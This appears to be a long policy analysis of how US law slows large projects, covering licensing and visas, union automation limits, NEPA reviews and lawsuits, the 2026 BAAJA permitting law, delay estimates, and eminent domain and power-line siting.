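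Wartime employers dealt with a shortage of skilled metalworkers by splitting skilled jobs into simple ones and training people quickly. Unions helped by setting aside many of their own rules, as the Department of Labor's *Thirty-First Annual Report of the Secretary of Labor* records. AI systems could ease similar shortages today by talking novices through tasks by phone, and Forethought's estimate of a tenfold gain depends partly on such novices. But an unlicensed worker who follows good advice and wires a switchboard correctly may still be breaking state law. Unless states change their rules, the number of licensed electricians available to do or supervise the work will limit how much novices can add.

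### The raid at the Georgia battery plant

Immigration enforcement can remove workers from a site that already has all its other permissions. On 4 September 2025 federal agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Ellabell, Georgia. They detained 475 workers (Han, 2026, *Over 300 Korean workers take legal action against US gov't over Georgia*), 317 of them South Korean (Kang, 2026, *Georgia Hyundai ICE Raid*). Many had come to install and set up equipment. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said a week later that the raid would delay the plant by at least two to three months.

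Much of the dispute was about visas. A B-1 business visa lets a foreign technician install machinery that an overseas company has sold to an American buyer, but it does not allow ordinary construction work, and the two are hard to tell apart on a building site. The main visa for skilled staff, the H-1B, has an annual quota and suits long-term jobs better than a three-month installation. Kang (2026) reported in *South Korea US visa* that, a year after the raid, the United States and South Korea had still not agreed on a special visa for short-term technicians.

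More than 300 of the Korean workers have started filing claims with nine federal agencies, which they must do before they can sue (Reuters, *South Korean workers challenging Trump administration over Georgia raid, CNN reports*, 2026). A Colombian worker has filed a separate $2 million claim, saying that he had a valid work permit but spent nearly nine months in detention before the government deported him (Manins, *ICE faces $2M claim over unprecedented raid at Hyundai site in Georgia*, 2026).

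### Which limits remain if robots do the work?

A factory staffed by robots would avoid most of the problems that the War Manpower Commission faced, because robots do not quit, earn overtime or need visas. People would still have to build the first robot factories, subject to the licensing and immigration rules described above. Much of the specialised equipment would probably come from Asia, along with technicians to install it, as happened at Ellabell.

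Strikes at a mostly automated factory would involve fewer people but could still do great damage. Crowther's definitions cover a strike by maintenance workers that shuts an entire engine plant, and the largest strike of 1944 was by foremen in the Detroit area. The few technicians who keep an automated factory's machines running would have similar power until robots could replace them too. The factory would also depend on ports, railways and suppliers whose workers can strike.

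Union contracts can restrict automation. Dockworkers at US ports from Maine to Texas struck for three days in October 2024, partly over machines that could replace them. In February 2025 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a contract that bars fully automated equipment and allows semi-automated machinery only on agreed staffing terms. This is a ceiling in the sense used earlier, because a port that must staff each new machine cannot grow faster than it can hire. The contract lasts until 30 September 2030, and Congress or a new contract could change the restrictions.

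A new robot factory would not start with such a contract. Employers without a union have no duty to bargain over automation. Unionised employers generally have to bargain over the effects of automation on workers, but do not have to reach agreement. Union limits are therefore likely to slow automation most where unions are already strong, such as at ports and older car plants. If car companies converted those plants to make robots, as Todd and *AI 2027* imagine, they would have to deal with the unions already there.

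## How do environmental review and lawsuits hold up a project?

A company can have the land, money and electricians for a data centre and still lack a federal permit it needs. Suppose the site is private farmland, and the access road and substation would fill three acres of wetland. If the Clean Water Act protects that wetland, the company needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill it. Because the Corps can refuse the permit, it must do a NEPA study before deciding.

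### What triggers a review

NEPA covers "major federal actions". For an action to qualify, an agency must have substantial control over it and some discretion about the outcome, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Projects that need federal permits, use federal land or receive large federal grants often meet that test.

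Many data centres are built on private land with private money and get their zoning and building permits from local government, so the buildings do not trigger NEPA. An air permit for gas turbines does not trigger it either, because in 1974 Congress exempted actions under the Clean Air Act. Connections to the site trigger it more often, such as a power line across a national forest, an interstate gas pipeline or a road through a marsh. A developer may therefore finish the building and then have to wait for its power line.

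### Three levels of study

| Level of review | When an agency uses it | Limits since 2023 | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The type of action normally has no significant effect | Usually no study | 95% or more |
| Environmental assessment | Significant effects are unlikely or unknown | 75 pages, one year | About 4% |
| Environmental impact statement | Significant effects are reasonably foreseeable | 150 to 300 pages, two years | 1% or less |

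The Corps approves many small fills in advance through nationwide permits, which set standard conditions for a category of work. For commercial buildings the limit is generally half an acre, so a developer who can reroute the road to fill less than that avoids a separate review. For a three-acre fill, the Corps would probably write an assessment. If it found no significant impact, the study would end there. If it expected significant harm, it would have to prepare an impact statement, unless the developer agreed to measures, such as restoring wetland elsewhere, that reduced the harm below that level.

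To prepare an impact statement, the agency publishes a notice, collects comments from the public, other agencies and tribes, and compares the proposal with alternatives, including doing nothing. It can still approve the project if the study is unfavourable. A wetland permit also requires the state to certify that the work will meet its water-quality standards, so a state can block a permit that the Army Corps of Engineers wants to issue.

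### From approval to lawsuit

NEPA has no general clause that lets opponents sue, so they rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows challenges only to final decisions. A suit therefore usually starts after the review ends and adds to the delay from the review.

A plaintiff must show a concrete injury, such as the loss of a marsh where its members watch birds. A purely financial loss does not count under NEPA. The judge reviews the agency's record, without a trial, to decide whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important problem or contradicted its own evidence. Plaintiffs often argue that an agency split a project into pieces so that none looked significant, or used an exclusion that did not apply.

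If the plaintiff wins, the court usually sends the decision back to the agency, which is called a remand. What matters most to the builder is whether the court also cancels the approval, which is called vacatur. If it does, the developer must stop filling the wetland until the Corps has redone the study and decided again. Otherwise, the permit stays in force and work can continue while the Corps repairs the study. Until BAAJA, vacatur was the ordinary remedy, although judges weighed the seriousness of the error against the disruption vacatur would cause. A judge could also issue an injunction, an order to stop work. If the plaintiff was likely to win and faced harm that no later ruling could repair, the judge could issue a preliminary injunction before ruling on who was right.

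The dispute over the Dakota Access oil pipeline went through most of these stages. The Corps approved a crossing beside the Standing Rock Sioux reservation after an assessment, without a full impact statement. In 2017 a judge found gaps in the assessment but left the approval in place while the Corps filled them. In 2020 the same judge ordered an impact statement, cancelled the approval for the crossing and told the company to shut down the pipeline. An appeals court upheld the cancellation in 2021 but reversed the shutdown, and the oil kept flowing throughout, as it had since 2017.

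### Why the risk of a suit lengthens the study

Few environmental reviews end in court. Each year, more than 100,000 federal actions are subject to NEPA and courts hear 100 to 150 NEPA cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). But most of those actions are routine, and large projects are much more likely to be challenged in court. A Resources for the Future study, cited in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), found that opponents sued over half of the wind projects that completed an impact statement.

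Officials who expect a lawsuit have good reason to make their reviews longer than necessary. An agency that leaves out a subject can lose in court, while one that studies too many is rarely penalized. The Congressional Research Service mentions a plaintiff who sued an agency for preparing an impact statement when an exclusion might have been enough, and the plaintiff lost. Officials can also answer every public comment at length in case it becomes a legal claim. By 2020 the average impact statement ran to more than 600 pages, according to a House Natural Resources Committee memo (2025) that argued for cutting NEPA back.

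The agency wins most of these cases, but the lawsuit can still delay the project. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster permitting, reports in *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* that the median time from final approval to final ruling is nearly two years even when the agency wins. A developer can build during that time unless a judge orders a stop, but lenders may hesitate to fund a plant whose permit a court could cancel. The institute adds that the uncertainty raises the cost of capital and discourages marginal projects. Projects never proposed because of this uncertainty do not appear in lawsuit records.

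### How Congress and the courts narrowed NEPA before BAAJA

Congress set the page limits and deadlines in the table in 2023, as part of a deal on the federal debt. Appendices do not count towards the page limits, and agencies can extend the deadlines. The only new right to sue lets developers ask a court to enforce a deadline that an agency has missed. Signal Peak Energy sued over its planned Montana coal mine expansion in February 2024, before the agency's deadline had passed. A judge ruled the claim premature that August, and the impact statement came out in June 2025. Congress added a faster option in July 2025, under which a developer who pays 125% of the expected cost of an impact statement should get it within a year.

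The Supreme Court went further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved the railway in 2021, after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Eagle County, in Colorado, argued that the Board should also have studied the oil wells and refineries the line would serve. The appeals court in Washington agreed, as Best Best & Krieger's *Split D.C. Circuit Panel Holds that CEQ Lacks Authority* describes.

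The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It held that an agency may limit its study to the project under review, and that courts must defer to the agency on what to cover and how deeply. It added that a flawed study is not enough to cancel an approval unless there is reason to believe the agency might have refused the project after a better one. In the wetland example, the Corps could probably study the road and substation and leave out the emissions of the power plants that would supply the servers.

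The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had issued the central NEPA regulations since 1978 to keep agencies' methods uniform. In 2024 an appeals panel held that the Council lacked the authority to issue them, and in February 2025, on President Trump's instruction, the Council rescinded them all, effective 11 April. Each agency now writes its own procedures and has room to simplify them, but a power line that needs approval from three agencies may have to meet three sets of procedures.

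### BAAJA's review deadlines

Four senators, two from each party, introduced BAAJA on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and the House accepted the Senate's text by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later. Its limits on lawsuits resemble those of the SPEED Act, which the House had passed in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026) compares the SPEED Act with the older law.

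BAAJA makes it easier for agencies to do less study. The bill as introduced let an agency combine several exclusions to cover one project, or rely on a state or tribal review in place of its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). The early-November draft also freed agencies from considering research published after they announce a study. Bookbinder objects in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that an impact statement can take years, so an agency could ignore much new science that people had submitted before the comment deadline.

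Developers can also sue to enforce deadlines for the steps leading up to a permit. The bill as introduced had unusual penalties for late agencies. Senior career officials responsible for a late review would have to spend at least half of each working week fixing the delay, and the agency head could not travel more than 25 miles from their post on official business until the permits were out. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, questions whether the Constitution allows this. Deadlines also do not supply the staff to do the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must pay to rebuild the agencies' staff if it wants them to issue permits well.

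### BAAJA's limits on lawsuits

Opponents now have 150 days to sue over a NEPA review, down from a default of six years. If the Corps issued the wetland permit on 1 March 2027 and the clock started that day, they would have until 29 July 2027 instead of 1 March 2033. The change will probably make little difference to most suits. Bookbinder, who opposed the bill, thinks 150 days is plenty for anyone who took part in the review, because plaintiffs already file as fast as they can. The new limit mainly prevents rare late suits, but that could still help a developer whose lender wants certainty about the project's legal status.

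Only people who raised an issue during the comment period can sue over it, and they must allege "direct harm", a term that Bookbinder says the bill left undefined. Groups therefore have a reason to comment on every issue they might later want to sue over.

Suits now start in federal appeals courts instead of district courts. Most go to the appeals court for the region where the project is, while challenges to gas pipelines and other projects under two federal energy laws go to the appeals court in Washington, according to Democrats on ENR and EPW, the two Senate committees that wrote the bill. This removes one round of litigation, but lawyers caution that it may not produce faster results, according to Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push*.

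The change in remedies matters most for speed. A court that finds a NEPA study inadequate can now only send it back, and the permit stays in force while the agency corrects it. A court also can't halt work early in a case solely because a NEPA violation is likely. BAAJA therefore takes NEPA suits off the critical path. The developer could destroy the wetland and finish the road and substation before the court ruled, and the court could then only require a better study.

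Suits under other laws can still stop a project. An Arnold & Porter memo commissioned by C2ES Action (2026) concludes that BAAJA leaves most remedies under those laws unchanged. Wetland permits are one exception. In the early-November draft, courts reviewing them under the Clean Water Act could order the Corps to fix a defect only if it posed an "imminent and substantial danger" to health or the environment. BAAJA also makes it harder for states to refuse water-quality certificates, because a refusal now requires "clear and convincing evidence". It does not change local zoning, nuisance suits or state environmental-review laws.

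### Can an agency take a permit back?

A federal permit has never fully protected a project from the government that issued it. In August 2025 the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80% built and had all its federal permits. A judge let work resume a month later.

With some exceptions, BAAJA bars agencies from revoking, suspending or materially changing a federal permit in effect on or after 6 November 2026. It also lets developers sue for relief. The early-November draft covered only projects that already held every federal permit they needed. It let agencies act to prevent harm to health or the environment, and it required developers to prove bad faith to collect additional damages.

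The sharpest legal disagreement, which the courts will have to settle, is over how broadly to read an exception for action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation". Seventeen state attorneys general warned that the provision could lock in unlawful permits. Bookbinder argues that it shields any project with a federal permit from later changes in federal law, because an agency that misjudged an exception could owe billions. The memo for C2ES Action argues that the exception is broad enough to let agencies apply new general rules to existing projects, and that ordinary inspections and penalties would rarely count as changing a permit. But a broader exception gives developers less protection, because a hostile administration could write a new rule and then act under it.

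### Supporters and opponents

Unions and the clean-energy industry backed the law, and environmental and tribal groups opposed it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). Supporters accept easier permits for gas pipelines in exchange for easier permits for power lines, solar and wind. C2ES Action, the advocacy partner of a climate-policy group, cites modelling it helped commission, in which the law lowers household electricity prices and cuts carbon dioxide from power plants. In *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA* (2026), the law professor Vladeck called the changes to grid planning long overdue but objected that the bill had reached the Senate floor without a hearing or a committee report.

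Environmental groups think the limits on remedies will make NEPA ineffective. Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, published by the environmental law group Earthjustice, that without those remedies the law will be almost impossible to enforce against an agency acting in bad faith. The group's advocacy arm, Earthjustice Action (2026), predicts "a gas rush that will fuel dirty data centers". Bookbinder imagines an agency approving a coal plant based on a two-page impact statement, since the most a court could do is order it to write more.

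The memo for C2ES Action argues that agencies will still need serious studies to defend their permits under other environmental laws. This argument is strongest where another law sets a firm standard, as with water pollution, and weak where NEPA was the only law requiring a study. Bookbinder also concedes that courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over bad studies, because agencies usually reached the same decision again. If so, opponents have lost less, and developers have gained less time, than either side expects.

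The loss is easier to identify for tribes. Tribal leaders opposed the bill almost unanimously, according to *BAAJA Advances, Despite Outcry from Tribal Nations and Advocates* (Wild, 2026). They warned that it could weaken their right to be consulted and endanger culturally important sites (Oxendine, 2026, *Senate advances permitting bill despite tribal opposition*). The early-November draft let a federal agency override tribal historic-preservation officers when "other considerations" outweighed preservation, and made that choice hard to challenge in court. A developer can restore a wetland elsewhere or pay a fine for pollution, but correcting a study cannot restore a burial ground that has already been bulldozed.

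### When evidence could arrive

BAAJA's limits on remedies and its 150-day window for filing suit took effect at signing, but agencies have until 1 June 2027 to write new review procedures. The law's effect will therefore show first in suits over reviews done under the old procedures. If an agency began an impact statement on 1 June 2027 and took the two years allowed since 2023, it would finish in June 2029, and the window for suing would close in late October 2029. Assessments will give earlier results, but they cover smaller projects.

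Even then, it will be hard to say how much BAAJA itself achieved. The 2023 deadlines, *Seven County*, the withdrawal of the central regulations and the option to pay for faster review all came within about two years of one another, and each could shorten reviews. Researchers might learn more by comparing NEPA suits with suits under laws whose remedies BAAJA left alone. If opponents sue under those laws instead, permits will still be at risk in court.

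## How much time does legal friction add, according to the measurements?

Researchers know fairly well how long environmental reviews, lawsuits and waits for a grid connection last in the United States, but much less about how much sooner projects would open without them. A three-year review does not delay a project if the builder needed those three years anyway to raise money and finish the design.

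### Impact statements

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements that federal agencies finished in that period. The Council measured the time from an agency's public notice that it would prepare a statement to the final version. The median fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, and 41% of the 2024 statements took two years or less.

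Critics of NEPA often quote an average of 4.5 years instead. That figure comes from an older set of 1,276 statements finished between 2010 and 2018, which the Council on Environmental Quality's *EIS Timelines* describes. It is higher partly because it runs until the agency's formal decision, usually about three months after the final statement, but mainly because it is a mean, which a few very slow reviews can pull up. Between 2010 and 2024 agencies finished 542 statements within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. On the older measure, the median for 2010–2018 was 3.5 years. By 2021–2024 the mean had dropped to 3.8 years and the median to 2.5.

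It is too early to credit the two-year deadline set in 2023 with this improvement, because many of the statements finished by 2024 had begun before it. Agencies can also shorten the measured time without finishing any sooner, by doing more of the work before the public notice. On the other hand, the Council's measured times include pauses, even those the developer caused.

No government-wide figures exist for how long the shorter types of review take. Transportation Department assessments that began and ended between 2021 and 2023 averaged 9.6 months, so the average excludes any still unfinished at the end of 2023.

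### Lawsuits

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster permitting, has published two counts of NEPA cases. One, *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, covers 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022, of which agencies won about 80%. On average, 4.2 years passed between publication of the environmental study and the end of the appeal. *Permitting Purgatory* (MacGregor 2025), a memo for Republicans on a House committee, gives 4.2 years as the time litigation takes. But the figure includes the months before anyone sued and leaves out every case that ended in a trial court.

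The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* added trial court cases, for a total of more than 1,400. The median project spent 19 months in court, and 7% spent more than six years there. In 26% of rulings, the court found a legal flaw. Energy projects waited a median of three years from final approval to the final ruling. *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow 2025) gives a similar median of 18 months for suits that opponents lose.

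Law professor Eric Biber thinks these durations may be overestimates. In Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025), he notes that the institute counted only cases with a decision in the legal database Westlaw, and that cases which settle may end sooner. He also objects that a low success rate does not make the suits frivolous, and that the institute did not count the projects nobody sued over. Agencies have kept winning most appeals. In *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, Danko, Hernandez and Wagner counted 32 appeals rulings that year, of which agencies won 22 outright and lost three.

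A lawsuit can delay work even when no court order blocks it. In 2012 the Forest Service approved a project to thin 7,000 acres of forest in California, and an environmental group sued the next year. A judge stopped the work in February 2017 and lifted the order in March 2018, and the agency won the appeal in June 2019. The work had still not begun in earnest when a wildfire burned the whole site in 2020. The court order accounts for only 13 months of that delay. If other projects follow the same pattern, BAAJA's limits on such orders will save only part of the time that lawsuits take.

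### Which large projects end up in court

Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, linked reviews, lawsuits and results for 355 energy and transport projects whose environmental impact statements agencies finished between 2010 and mid-2018. They found lawsuits against 28% of the projects. The rate differed widely by sector, and the article gives two figures for pipelines, 50% and 56%.

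| Sector | Projects | Average review (years) | Share facing a suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 2.4 | 64% |
| Pipelines | 18 | 2.1 | 50–56% |
| Wind | 13 | 3.6 | 38% |
| Transmission lines | 42 | 3.8 | 31% |
| New highways | 31 | 9.6 | 26% |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 7.1 | 20% |

Bennon and Wilson suggest that the pattern depends partly on whose money is at risk, though they cannot separate this effect from other differences between the sectors. A solar company risks its own capital, so it would rather finish the study quickly and face a suit. A state highway department spends public money and can keep revising the study until little is left to sue over. If so, time spent on review partly replaces time spent on lawsuits, and a reform that shortens reviews could lead to more suits.

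Only 47% of the 355 projects were operating by autumn 2022, at least four years after the final statement, so something other than the review was delaying or stopping many of them. Another 24% were under construction, 16% were still in planning, and developers had cancelled 14%.

Resources for the Future's *Most Renewable Projects Overcome Lawsuits and Move Through Federal Review Faster* supports the same conclusion. It found that wind and solar projects that faced lawsuits took about as long to start operating as those that did not. Most suits may have run alongside other work without delaying it, or opponents may tend to sue over well-funded projects that would otherwise have finished sooner. Nearly a third of the solar projects faced suits, half the rate in Bennon and Wilson's sample, which shows how much such rates can vary when there are so few projects.

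### Waiting for the grid

Before a new power plant can connect to the grid, engineers study how it would affect the network and what new equipment it would need, and then its developer signs an agreement with the grid operator. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), an annual report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tracks the plants waiting to connect.

The 2026 edition, which the American Public Power Association summarises, covers grids with about 98% of US generating capacity. In 2025 the median time from request to agreement was well over three years, and from request to commercial operation it was more than five. Of the capacity that joined the queues between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75%. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association that campaigns for faster connections, puts the median time in the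 queue at 60 months in 2025, up from 20 in 2005.

These waits are only partly legal. Federal rules shape how most grid operators study requests and who pays for upgrades, but building the upgrades also takes time. Texas offers a rough comparison, because federal connection procedures do not apply to its main grid. Texas lets plants connect before all the upgrades are ready and cuts their output when the lines are full. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee puts the saving at about two years, in a summary promoting a bill to spread this approach. Texas differs in other ways too, so two years is probably the most that the rules alone could explain.

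PJM, the largest US grid operator, has changed its process. According to its *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026), the new review is designed to take one to two years, and no backlog remains from earlier queues. That duration is still a target, because the first 715 projects entered the review only in August 2026. Berkeley Lab's figures cover power plants, not data centres, which apply for their supply through separate utility processes.

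### Higher costs as a form of friction

Law can also make each project more expensive, so the same budget builds less. Brooks and Liscow (2023) found in *Infrastructure Costs* that real spending per new mile of interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Labour and material prices explained little of the rise. Changes in income and housing prices statistically explained about half of it, which fits their idea that residents, especially richer ones, gained more say over where roads went and what they looked like. Liscow notes that after NEPA, highways became more winding and gained more noise barriers.

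Wiebe (2025), in *Infrastructure costs*, reran Brooks and Liscow's analysis and found the results robust. But the evidence that costs rose is stronger than the evidence for why they rose, and Brooks and Liscow call their evidence for "citizen voice" only suggestive. NEPA arrived in the same decade as several other environmental laws and a broader movement against urban highways. With a fixed budget, a tripled cost per mile would cut the miles built by two-thirds, so the effect is more a limit on output than a delay.

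Cost estimates from lobby groups are weaker evidence. The National Association of Manufacturers, which campaigns for lighter regulation, has estimated that all federal rules cost trillions of dollars a year. That total mixes permits with every other kind of rule, and nobody can convert it into months lost on a factory. The paperwork itself costs little for a large project. Bennon and Wilson cite Energy Department figures for 2003–2012 that average $5.8 million for an impact statement and $110,000 for an assessment.

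### Why a long process is not the same as a long delay

Harder projects get longer reviews. A pipeline that crosses rivers and tribal land would take longer to design, finance and build under any legal system, so comparing it with a simple project exaggerates the delay the review added. Reviews also overlap with other work, because the developer can buy land, negotiate with customers and wait in the grid queue while an agency writes its study.

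Leaving out abandoned projects biases the figures the other way. The Council excludes withdrawn statements from its data, and no dataset includes plants that companies never proposed because they expected a fight. The averages therefore omit the largest loss that law can cause, which is a project that never gets built.

Most projects never need a full environmental impact statement. Resources for the Future found that only 10% of the solar capacity and 3.7% of the wind capacity built over its study period had gone through any NEPA review. The median plant in the grid queues still took more than five years to start operating, so NEPA cannot explain most of that wait.

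Advocates on each side draw different conclusions where evidence is missing. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental rules, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. Liscow calls permitting a "likely cause" of some of the country's trouble with building. Bennon and Wilson object to studies that treat missing data on the cost of NEPA as a sign that the cost is low. They add that researchers accept NEPA's environmental benefits on reasoning that is no better supported.

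### Estimates of cause and effect

Two recent studies come closer to isolating the delay that part of the legal process adds. *State Capacity and Clean Energy Investment* (Wright 2026) compares solar projects on either side of the borders between Army Corps of Engineers districts, where land and markets are similar but different offices handle wetland permits. When one office had an unusually heavy load of work unrelated to energy, the solar projects on its side took 96 to 144 days longer to start operating or drop out. They were about as likely to go ahead as before.

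That is the effect of an overworked office, not of the whole permit requirement. Wright's sample also includes projects that needed no Corps permit, so the delay for those that did may be longer. The finding still supports the view that staff shortages, which deadlines cannot fix, are part of the problem.

Liu (2025), in *Permitting, Litigation Risk, and Energy Infrastructure Investment*, studied how past lawsuits affect later wetland permits. Each additional past lawsuit lengthened the average review by 21 days, or 25%, which implies a usual review of about 12 weeks. After a court had ruled against a permit, reviews took 206 days longer. If the ruling came from a higher court and set a precedent, the delay disappeared because agencies knew what the law required. Developers were also 4% less likely to enter places with a history of litigation, which gives some idea of how many projects the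 other datasets miss.

Liu estimates that obtaining permits costs the average renewable project about 14% of its expected net profit. Local zoning was the largest burden, at about $2.3 million, compared with $0.7 million for a history of lawsuits. So federal review, the best-measured part of legal friction, may not be the most costly.

Officials have shortened or skipped the review in only a few cases so far. After President Trump declared an energy emergency in 2025, the Interior Department set limits of 14 days for an environmental assessment and about 28 for an impact statement. In May 2025 it completed its first 14-day review of a hard-rock mine, according to a memo by MacGregor. This shows that an agency can write a review in two weeks, but not that the mine will open years earlier. MacGregor also complains in the memo that some geothermal projects took close to two years even under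 categorical exclusions, which normally require no study.

### Legal delay against equipment waits

In 2025 buyers typically waited two to three years for a large transformer, and makers of large gas turbines were often quoting delivery in 2029 or later. These waits are at least as long as the median impact statement takes. A 2.2-year review adds no time if the company can order a turbine with a four-year wait on the first day of the review, but it adds the full 2.2 years if the company's lender will not pay a deposit until the agency approves the plant.

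The grid queue can hide legal delay in the same way. If a solar farm has to wait five years for its connection, finishing its review a year earlier won't get it running any sooner. For many power projects today, the length of the review matters less than how the law affects when developers are willing to commit money.

### A range for the delay

By a rough calculation, a project that needs an impact statement would lose about a year and a half on average. The statement takes 2.2 years, and if half of that overlaps with work the developer had to do anyway, it adds 1.1 years. Opponents sue over about 28% of such projects, and the median suit lasts about 1.6 years, so lawsuits would add another 0.45 years on average if every suit stopped all work. A project that needs only a 9.6-month assessment would lose about five months before any lawsuit, assuming the same overlap.

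State and local permits could add to either figure, and long waits for equipment could reduce both to zero. A reasonable estimate is therefore that law adds six months to two years to a typical large US energy or industrial project, not counting the grid queue. For a power plant, grid connection rules might add up to two more years.

Confidence in this range is low, with perhaps a 60% chance that the true average falls inside it. The overlap is a guess, and no national dataset covers state and local permits. Individual projects can also fall far outside the range. Wright calculates that one in ten of the statements in the Council's data took more than 8.3 years, and developers cannot know in advance which projects will be slow.

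## Who can refuse a site or a power line, and when can they be overruled?

A developer with every federal permit can still lose a project because a farmer won't sell, a state won't approve the power line or a town votes against the site. Governments can usually force a sale for a public project, and since BAAJA federal regulators can override states on more power lines than before. But almost nothing in federal law overrides a town that refuses a data centre on private land.

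### Landowners and eminent domain

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets a government take private property for "public use" if it pays "just compensation". Courts read that as market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, with nothing added for the owner's attachment to the place. A power company usually takes only an easement, a permanent right to run wires over the land. The owner keeps the land and gets paid for the drop in the property's value.

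Where Congress has authorised and funded a project, a federal agency can still take land about as fast as the Army did at Hanford. Under a 1931 statute, it gets title once it files a declaration of taking and deposits its estimate of the price with the court. Private companies can take land only if a law gives them that power. Utilities, railways and pipelines often have it, but a company building a data centre or a robot factory would need a city to condemn the land on its behalf.

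In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed a Connecticut city to take property for private development. The city wanted to clear a neighbourhood beside a new Pfizer research centre for offices, a hotel and housing, but Susette Kelo and eight other owners refused to sell. The Court held, by five votes to four, that economic development counts as a public use even if private firms end up with the land. The owners' lawsuit, filed in December 2000, held up the plan for four and a half years. Pfizer announced in 2009 that it was leaving, and the cleared land stayed empty for years.

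The majority noted that states could set stricter rules, and more than 40 of them did. Florida barred almost all takings for private development. Many other states still allowed takings in "blighted" areas and defined blight loosely. The law professor Ilya Somin argues that reforms of this kind changed little. Michigan's experience is the most relevant to factories. In 1981 its supreme court let Detroit condemn the homes of more than 4,000 people for a General Motors plant. The court overruled that decision in 2004, and two years later voters added a ban on such takings to the state constitution. They also required that anyone who loses their main home be paid at least 125% of its market value.

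Most of these state limits exempt utilities, so a company can often force a power line across a farm but cannot force the farmer to sell the land for the data centre the line would supply.

Power lines need eminent domain more than data centres do because one owner's refusal can block a whole route, which is known as the holdout problem. Suppose a line crosses 300 properties and each owner, independently, has a 99% chance of agreeing to a fair price. The chance that all 300 agree is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Owners also gain by waiting, since the last one to sign can demand much of what the entire line is worth. Eminent domain limits the payment to market value, and most owners then settle without a trial.

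Owners can still delay a project before condemnation begins. On the Piedmont Reliability Project, a planned 67-mile line through Maryland, many owners refused to let surveyors onto their land, and the developer had to sue for access in 2025.

Data centre developers can often get around an owner who refuses to sell by redrawing the site boundary or buying a different farm. They also buy through shell companies and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so sellers don't learn how rich the buyer is. Residents resent the secrecy. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that Amazon has stopped circulating these agreements to shed a reputation for backroom dealing.

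### Why power lines need each state's consent

When Congress first regulated interstate electricity in 1935, it let the states decide whether power lines could be built, because most utilities served customers near their own power plants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federalism and the Electricity Markets*, state utility commissions kept exclusive authority to permit the construction and operation of transmission lines. Natural gas fields, however, were far from the cities that used the gas, so Congress gave federal regulators control of interstate pipelines in 1938 and gave approved pipeline companies the power of eminent domain in 1947.

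The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) now regulates both, but its powers over them are very unequal. *Clearing the Path for Power* (2025), by Americans for Clean Energy Grid, a coalition that campaigns for more transmission, compares the two systems.

| | Interstate gas pipeline | Interstate power line, before BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the route | FERC, for the whole length | Each state along the way |
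| Whose benefits count | The public interest as a whole | Usually those of the state deciding |
| Eminent domain | Comes with FERC's approval | Depends on each state's law |

A state in the middle of a power line's route hosts the towers but may receive none of the power, so its regulators have little reason to approve the line under the system in the table.

States have still found ways to stop pipelines. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the PennEast pipeline company could condemn land owned by New Jersey, but PennEast cancelled the project three months later because the state had not issued the water-quality certificate and wetland permits it needed. BAAJA's higher standard of proof for refusing such certificates will make it harder for states to block pipelines this way.

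### SunZia and Grain Belt Express

The 550-mile SunZia line carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, who co-wrote BAAJA, used SunZia to introduce the bill to the public, according to Heatmap News' *Why Everyone Loves BAAJA's Transmission Section* (2026). SunZia's developers applied to cross federal land in 2008, and the environmental review began in 2009. The military objected to a route near the White Sands Missile Range, and the Interior Department did not approve the line until January 2015. Arizona approved it in 2016. New Mexico turned it down in 2018 because the application lacked detail about the route, then approved a revised version in 2022. The new route needed another federal review, which ended in May 2023, and construction began that September.

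SunZia's developers took 15 years to start building, and New Mexico's refusal accounts for at most about five of those years. Federal review, the military's objections and the search for customers took up much of the rest. The project therefore fits the argument Howard (2026) made to a House subcommittee in May. Howard argued that federal laws and agencies outside the subcommittee's remit cause most delays to lines and power plants, and that states should keep the lead in choosing routes.

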